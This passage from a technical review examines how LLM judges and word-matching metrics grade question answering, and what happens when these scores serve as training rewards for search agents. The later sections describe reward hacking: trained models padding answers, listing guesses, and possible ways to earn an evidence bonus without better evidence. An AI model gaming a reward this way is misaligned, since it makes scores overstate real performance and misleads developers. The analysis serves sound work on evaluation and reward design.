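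Later judges are much better at grading short answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared several scores with human labels for 1,288 answers to reading-comprehension questions. The correlation with the labels was 0.17 for exact match, 0.36 for token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5, and 0.85 for the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. They found no sign that judges favored answers from their own model. However, only one person labeled each answer, and Ho and colleagues dropped 39 of their 200 questions, mainly because the reference was wrong. The judge's correlation with the human labels also varied from 0.72 to 0.95 depending on which system had written the answers.

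Other studies report similarly high agreement when the judge has a reference. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), an LLM judge matched 97.5% of 3,212 human labels. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the judge agreed with a single annotator on 98% to 100% of answers to three kinds of factual question.

A judge can agree with people on most answers and still be biased. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a judge on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, and it agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers, often because they were right but not specific enough, and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Nearly all of its errors therefore lowered the score, and it accepted 62.1% of the answers, while people accepted 72.0%. For the correction, this gives s = 0.85 and f = 0.03.

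*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) measured how the direction of errors changes with the judge. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, graded 600 answers to very hard questions. Each model was tested with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, which gave 60 judge designs. Their average accuracy was 96.5%. This may be too high, because the "true" label for 553 of the answers was the verdict of at least 90% of the designs, so an error they shared would count as correct.

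A judge's design rarely affected its accuracy but did affect its leniency, the share of its errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Two judges that are both 96.5% accurate but differ by 56.1 points in leniency would give estimates of a system's accuracy about 4 points apart (2 × 3.5 × 0.561), enough to reverse the order of two close systems if different judges grade them. Reducing reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency, so it may be a safe way to save money.

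### Where current judges still fail

A judge that relies on the references shares their gaps. Feng and colleagues measured this by testing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge against fact-checked human labels.

| Method | Credit lost on correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| Token F1 | 67% | 7% |
| Reference-in-output check | 28% | 6% |
| LLM judge with references | 20% | 3% |
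| LLM judge with references and looked-up facts | 8% | 7% |

The last row is Feng and colleagues' own grader. If an answer matches a reference, the grader normally accepts it. Otherwise it uses a note based on Wikipedia. Another model call writes this note from the question alone, so that the answer can't influence the search. The extra facts let the grader accept many correct answers that the references lacked, at about four times the cost. But it also accepted more wrong answers, and with GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, its overall error was no lower than that of judges given only the references.

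LLM judges can also ignore a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced references with wrong names and terms, and told 13 judges to grade by the reference they were given. On science exam questions, GPT-4o often rejected answers that matched the new reference, so its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Examples, detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem for the judges that had it. In ordinary use, if a fact has changed since a judge was trained, the judge may reject an up-to-date answer even though it matches the reference.

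Long answers are hard to judge even with a good reference. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to choose the better of two paragraph-length answers or declare a tie. Its 7,323 comparisons were made hard on purpose, by pairing answers with similar votes or grades, or from similar models. People with doctorates matched the reference labels 79.9% of the time, while the best automatic method, OpenAI's o1-mini, did so 60.9% of the time. Judges rarely declared ties, and GPT-4o did so in only 9.2% of the English comparisons that people had called tied. The models tested are now old, so current ones may do better, but a high score on short answers doesn't show that they will do better on long ones.

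Some LLM judges do not give a verdict on every answer. In Feng and colleagues' study, GPT-6.1 Terra gave no verdict on 8% to 13% of the answers under the ordinary judging prompts. In their earlier tests with DeepSeek, 79% to 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct. Counting these answers as wrong will underestimate accuracy.

### Judging support

A judge given only the question, the reference and the output can't assess whether the scratchpad supports the output. For the Jordan question, those three texts are the same whether the model was given scratchpad A or scratchpad B, so the judge can't distinguish the two cases. To measure support, an evaluator has to give the judge the scratchpad and ask about support separately.

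Even then, the judge may reward an answer for being true. In a 2025 task at CLEF, a European evaluation conference, some systems answered questions from a given text and others graded the answers from 0 to 100. Šindelář and Bojar (2025), in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, deliberately mismatched some questions and texts. They paired a question about how bacteria produce human insulin with a text about a Czech party's election committee. A model answered from memory, and the judge, Gemma 3 27B, gave the answer 95 although the text never mentioned insulin. The same judge gave 100 to "FALSE, SECTION C" when the right answer was "TRUE, SECTION C". These are single examples, but Šindelář and Bojar report that the LLM judges in the task accepted both garbled pairs and answers to mixed-up questions.

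An LLM judge's average score can match the human average even when its individual scores don't match people's. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, using GPT-5.4 as a judge with access to the retrieved text. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge's average for support was 1.67 and people's was 1.63, but kappa, which measures agreement on individual answers beyond chance, was only 0.40. For correctness, the averages were 1.44 and 1.24, and kappa was 0.14. This judge may be adequate for estimating the overall level of support in this system, but it is unreliable for identifying which answers are unsupported.

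Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a survey of text-generation research that found fewer than 8% of studies using an LLM judge explicitly checked it against human judgments. The human labels used to test word-matching scores can also test LLM judges.

### What to report

A reader can interpret a score only if the report describes how the evaluator produced it. The entries on the right are examples.

| Item | Example |
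|---|---|
| Direction of containment | The program looked for the reference answer in the output |
| Text searched | Only the text after the last "Answer:" |
| Normalization | Lowercase, punctuation replaced with spaces, articles kept |
| Accepted answers | The dataset's aliases plus 14 added before scoring; the best match counts |
| Refusals and failed runs | Counted separately; failed runs score 0 |
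| Judge | Model version, date, full prompt and number of runs; it saw the question and references but not the scratchpad |
| Unscored answers | The judge declined 12 of 1,000, and a person graded them |
| Human check | 200 outputs per system, two labelers, kappa, and s and f for each system |
| Intervals | 95%, covering the choice of questions and of labeled outputs |

For a check on the scratchpad, the report should also state whether the program searched the text the model received or everything the retriever returned. The date an LLM judge was run matters because companies can change a hosted model without notice. Saving the judge's verdicts lets others check them later.

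The evaluator can compute the intervals with the bootstrap, which draws questions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the original, and then recomputes the scores. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. An evaluator comparing systems should keep all the answers to a question together, because a hard question lowers every system's score. If the result uses a correction, each round should also redraw the labeled sample.

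Fiedler recommends reporting whether and how a score was corrected, and whether the systems share the same error rates. If s − f is small or differs between the systems, the evaluator should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favorable result.

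## What happens when these scores are used as training rewards

Developers also use these scores to train search agents by reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question several times, searching as it goes, and a program scores each attempt. The training algorithm uses this score, called the reward, to adjust the model's parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Wan and colleagues had the model answer 64 questions eight times each at every step, so a single step required 512 scores. People can't label answers at that rate, which is why fast automatic scores are popular as rewards.

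An error in the score does more harm in training than in evaluation. If a metric accepts lists of guesses, an evaluation overstates the accuracy of a system that writes such lists, while a model trained on that metric learns to write more of them. Raising the reward without doing the intended task better is called reward hacking.

### From score to behavior

Many current training methods compare attempts at the same question:

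advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward of all attempts at that question

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO, the method in most of the studies below, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the advantages but not their order.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the question about the composer's date of birth, for which the reference is "2 June 1943". The table shows the advantage of each attempt under four rewards.

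| Attempt | Exact match | Token F1 | Token recall | Accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 1943 | +0.75 | +0.43 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| He was born on 2 June 1943 | −0.25 | +0.03 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| June 3, 1943 (wrong) | −0.25 | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| The passages do not say | −0.25 | −0.57 | −0.67 | −0.50 |

Training on exact match discourages the correct sentence as much as the wrong date, while training on token F1 encourages the wrong date more. The refusal gets 0, the lowest possible score, under all four rewards, so its advantage can never be positive. Training on these rewards therefore can't teach a model to refuse when its search has failed. F1 and recall also give a wrong answer that shares words with the reference a higher score than an honest refusal.

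### Padding and lists of guesses

Token recall does not penalize extra words. In *MASKSEARCH*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with token recall as the reward. Its answers grew much longer and included a lot of irrelevant information, and an LLM judge scored them well below those of models trained with other rewards.

They then subtracted a penalty for length:

penalty = 0.2 × log₂(answer length / (8 × reference length)), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.8

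This shortened the answers considerably, but the model began to list guesses within the permitted length. The formula allows this because the penalty starts only when the answer is more than eight times as long as the reference. If the reference is "1995" and the program counts words, a list of the eight years from 1990 to 1997 gets the full reward of 1, although its token F1 would be 0.22. An answer of any length gets at least 0.2 if it contains every word of the reference, whereas a short wrong answer may get 0.

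The third reward was a yes-or-no verdict from an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B. The model trained on it scored 34.71 points higher than the one trained on plain recall and 19.48 points higher than the one trained with the length penalty. The same judge supplied the reward and scored the comparison, so some of the lead may come from learning what this judge accepts. That probably doesn't explain the whole lead, given how much irrelevant text the recall-trained model added.

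Wu and colleagues still used token recall for their main results. Their 7-billion-parameter system averaged 71.01, compared with 67.74 for the earlier search agent Search-R1 when it was trained on their data. The recall scores don't show whether longer answers contributed to that difference.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem in *ZEROSEARCH*. When they used "exact match" as the reward in early experiments, their model wrote very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. Strict exact match, which they use for evaluation, could not have encouraged this because it gives 0 to any answer with extra words. The early reward was probably a reference-in-output check, which accepts any answer that contains the reference. A developer who reads that "exact match" caused padding should therefore check the reward code before drawing conclusions about strict exact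 match.

### Why F1 resists padding

Sun and colleagues solved the problem by switching to token F1. Once an answer contains the whole reference, every additional word lowers its score, so an answer consisting of only the reference gets the highest reward.

F1 can still favor a short list when the model is unsure. Suppose a model has four candidate answers with chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of being right. The candidates have the same length and share no words, and the model lists them without any other text.

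| Candidates listed | Expected token recall | Expected token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Each extra guess raises the expected reward under recall, but under F1 the best choice here is two guesses. In general, a second guess raises the expected F1 if it is more than half as likely to be right as the first.

Models trained on F1 seem to give mostly bare answers. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Search and Refine During Think*, trained a search agent called AutoRefine with F1 as its answer reward. Averaged over seven datasets, 40.5% of the 3-billion-parameter version's answers passed exact match and 43.9% contained the reference. Only 3.4% therefore contained the reference together with other words, so few answers padded the right answer or included it in a list. The prompt also asked for a concise answer, so the F1 reward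 may not be the only cause.

F1's partial credit rewards the wrong date in the example above, but it also rewards leaving out a detail the model is unlikely to get right. "June 1943" gets 0.80 against "2 June 1943", while a full date with the wrong day gets 0.67. If the model has less than a 40% chance of naming the right day, omitting the day gives a higher expected score. A user might also prefer the shorter date, although a strict judge could reject it as incomplete.

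### Higher scores without more correct answers

A rising reward can also come from learning the dataset's style, since dropping explanations raises F1 even when no more answers are correct.

*SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without a search tool, had an average exact match of 0.08% over seven datasets. Reinforcement learning, still without search, raised it to 26.38%. Sun and colleagues got 15.17% from the same model on questions from the same datasets with only a prompt, so the model probably knew many of those answers before training. The test samples may differ, but the comparison suggests that more than half of the gain could come from a change in the form of the answers.

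An evaluator can separate the two effects by having human graders or an LLM judge assess answers from before and after training. The comparison is also fairer if the untrained model is given a few worked examples of the required format.

### LLM judges as rewards

Wan and colleagues compared F1 with an LLM judge as the training reward and kept the rest of the training the same. They trained three agents with each reward and graded them with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents trained with the judge did much better than those trained with F1, even though the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model at a fifth of the price. An extra reward for following the required format made almost no difference.

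The final agent answered 71.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 61.4% for the original agent trained on F1. That gain can't be credited to the judge alone, because the final agent also had a different training algorithm and better training data, and it could recover from formatting errors at test time, which added 1.2 points by itself.

The two Gemini models agreed on 97.6% of 1,176 answers. Wan and colleagues read the 28 disagreements and found the cheaper model wrong in 15 and the stronger one in 13. This is reassuring for short answers with a reference, but a judge's error rate can change during training. If the judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, the model being trained will produce more of them, and the judge will make the error more often. A developer should therefore have people check answers from late in training, and grade the finished system with a judge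 from another model family.

A better judge doesn't help when the reference is wrong, because all of these rewards then discourage the right answer. Wan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check training examples sampled from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They discarded 62% for having incomplete or ambiguous questions, wrong references or references that left out valid answers. Gemini may have been too strict, but even a much lower rate of flawed examples would matter.

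### Paying for evidence

If every attempt at a hard question fails, the rewards are all 0, so the advantages are also 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. Some developers give partial credit for finding the evidence to distinguish between failed attempts.

AutoRefine writes notes on the results after each search, and its evidence reward depends on whether those notes contain the reference answer. The agent in *SIGHT* writes similar notes, which Zhong and colleagues call "self-evidence".

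| Final answer | Reference in the notes | AutoRefine | SIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 above 0 | yes or no | F1 | F1, plus 0.1 if the model searched |
| F1 of 0 | yes | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| F1 of 0 | no | 0 | 0 |

SIGHT also deducts 0.5 or 1 for breaking the required format. AutoRefine's formula, as written, requires all the words of the reference to occur in the notes, but they don't have to be next to each other.

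In both papers, an F1 above 0 counts as a correct answer, although a single word shared with the reference is enough to produce one. A long correct answer can also earn less than a wrong one. If the reference is one word, a correct answer of 20 words has an F1 of 0.095. Under either system, it earns slightly less than a wrong answer that shares no words with the reference but has the reference in its notes.

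Both teams measured the effect of the evidence reward by training versions without it and versions without the notes as well. The table shows average exact match over seven datasets.

| Model | Full system | No evidence reward | No notes or evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRefine, 3B base model | 40.5 | 37.6 | 31.2 |
| AutoRefine, 3B instruction-tuned model | 39.6 | 36.0 | 33.3 |
| SIGHT, 3B instruction-tuned model | 37.30 | 36.45 | 36.89 |

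The reward seems to help AutoRefine. It added 2.9 points for one model and 3.6 for the other, on a test of over 50,000 questions. The measure doesn't depend on the notes, so a model couldn't raise it just by writing the reference in them.

The evidence for SIGHT's reward is weaker. Removing the reward lowered the score by 0.85 points, but removing both the reward and the notes lowered it by only 0.41. Nearly all of the drop from removing the reward alone came from single-hop questions, where exact match fell by 1.70 points. On multi-hop questions, where partial credit should matter most, it fell by only 0.21. Differences this small could be due to chance in training.

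Even a bonus of 0.1 or 0.2 can distort training when every answer fails, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes the effect of the bonus's size. Suppose AutoRefine makes five attempts, all with an F1 of 0, and two have the reference in their notes. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.22 for the two attempts with the bonus and −0.82 for the others. A bonus of 1 would give the same advantages, so on the hardest questions the string check has as much influence on training as a full reward for a correct answer would.

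### Earning the evidence reward without better evidence

A model could earn this bonus in at least three ways that don't improve its evidence.

The model could copy more text into its notes. Notes that reproduce whole passages contain the reference answer whenever the passages do, even if the match is accidental, as in scratchpad B.

The model could write a remembered answer into its notes to earn the bonus, but the bonus applies only when its final answer shares no word with the reference. When the model is confident in the remembered answer, this has limited value, because giving that answer as its final answer earns more.

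It is more useful for the model to list several candidates in its notes and then choose one. It gets the answer reward if it chooses correctly, and the list may still earn the bonus if it doesn't. Wu and colleagues saw the same enumeration in final answers, but F1 doesn't penalize it in the notes.

Shi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that AutoRefine did not simply copy everything it retrieved into its notes. The notes were about 100 to 200 tokens long, while the retrieved documents were at least 600. As training progressed, the share of notes containing the reference answer approached the share of searches that returned it. The reward itself raised the notes' success rate by about 20%.

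These averages can't rule out remembered or guessed answers. Suppose the retrieved passages contain the reference answer for 50 of 100 questions, and the model's notes also contain it for 50. These could be the same 50 questions, or the model could have kept the reference in its notes for 40 of them and added it from memory for 10 others. A direct test would count how often the notes contain the reference when none of the retrieved passages do. The developer can run this test on saved attempts with almost no extra work.

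The reward could also require the reference answer to appear in both the notes and the retrieved text. This would avoid rewarding answers that the model remembered but the search didn't return, though it would still reward copied passages and chance matches. Searching the notes for a plausible wrong answer would help estimate how often chance matches occur, as it does for the scratchpad.

### Newer rewards

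*LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) bases the reward on an LLM judge's grade instead of word matching. The judge uses five grades, from incorrect (0) to fully correct (1), so a partly correct answer still receives some reward. The main reward is 0.9 times the grade. The model also gets a bonus of 0.5% of that amount for each use of a tool, such as a search, up to 15% after 30 uses. Formatting errors and repeated content reduce the reward.

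Because the bonus is a percentage of the answer reward, a wrong answer earns nothing for searching. The bonus is also too small to make up for a lower grade. A mostly correct answer earns 0.675, or 0.776 with the full bonus, still less than the 0.90 that a fully correct answer earns with no searches.

The bonus can still encourage unnecessary searches on easy questions. If all 16 attempts at a question are fully correct and have no deductions, their rewards differ only because of the number of tool calls. Nong and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation, so this small difference can have a large effect. Their 9-billion-parameter agent outscored its starting model on three benchmarks, including XBench (59.8% versus 51.1%). They also changed how much text the agent could keep and which search results it retained, so these gains don't measure the effect of the reward alone.

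*QREF* (2026) rewards search results instead of notes. A separate model rewrites the agent's queries before they go to the search engine. Its reward depends on how many of the people, places or other entities needed for the current step appear in the results, compared with the results of the agent's original queries. Writing a remembered answer in the notes therefore earns nothing, and putting it in a query could earn a reward only if the search then returns needed entities.

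This also gives credit for intermediate facts that a search for the final answer would miss. For the question about *Big Fish*, a query that finds Andrew Lippa could earn a reward before the agent has found the theater. However, someone has to list the entities needed for each step of the training questions. If the list is empty, the reward is 0 and the example contributes nothing to training.
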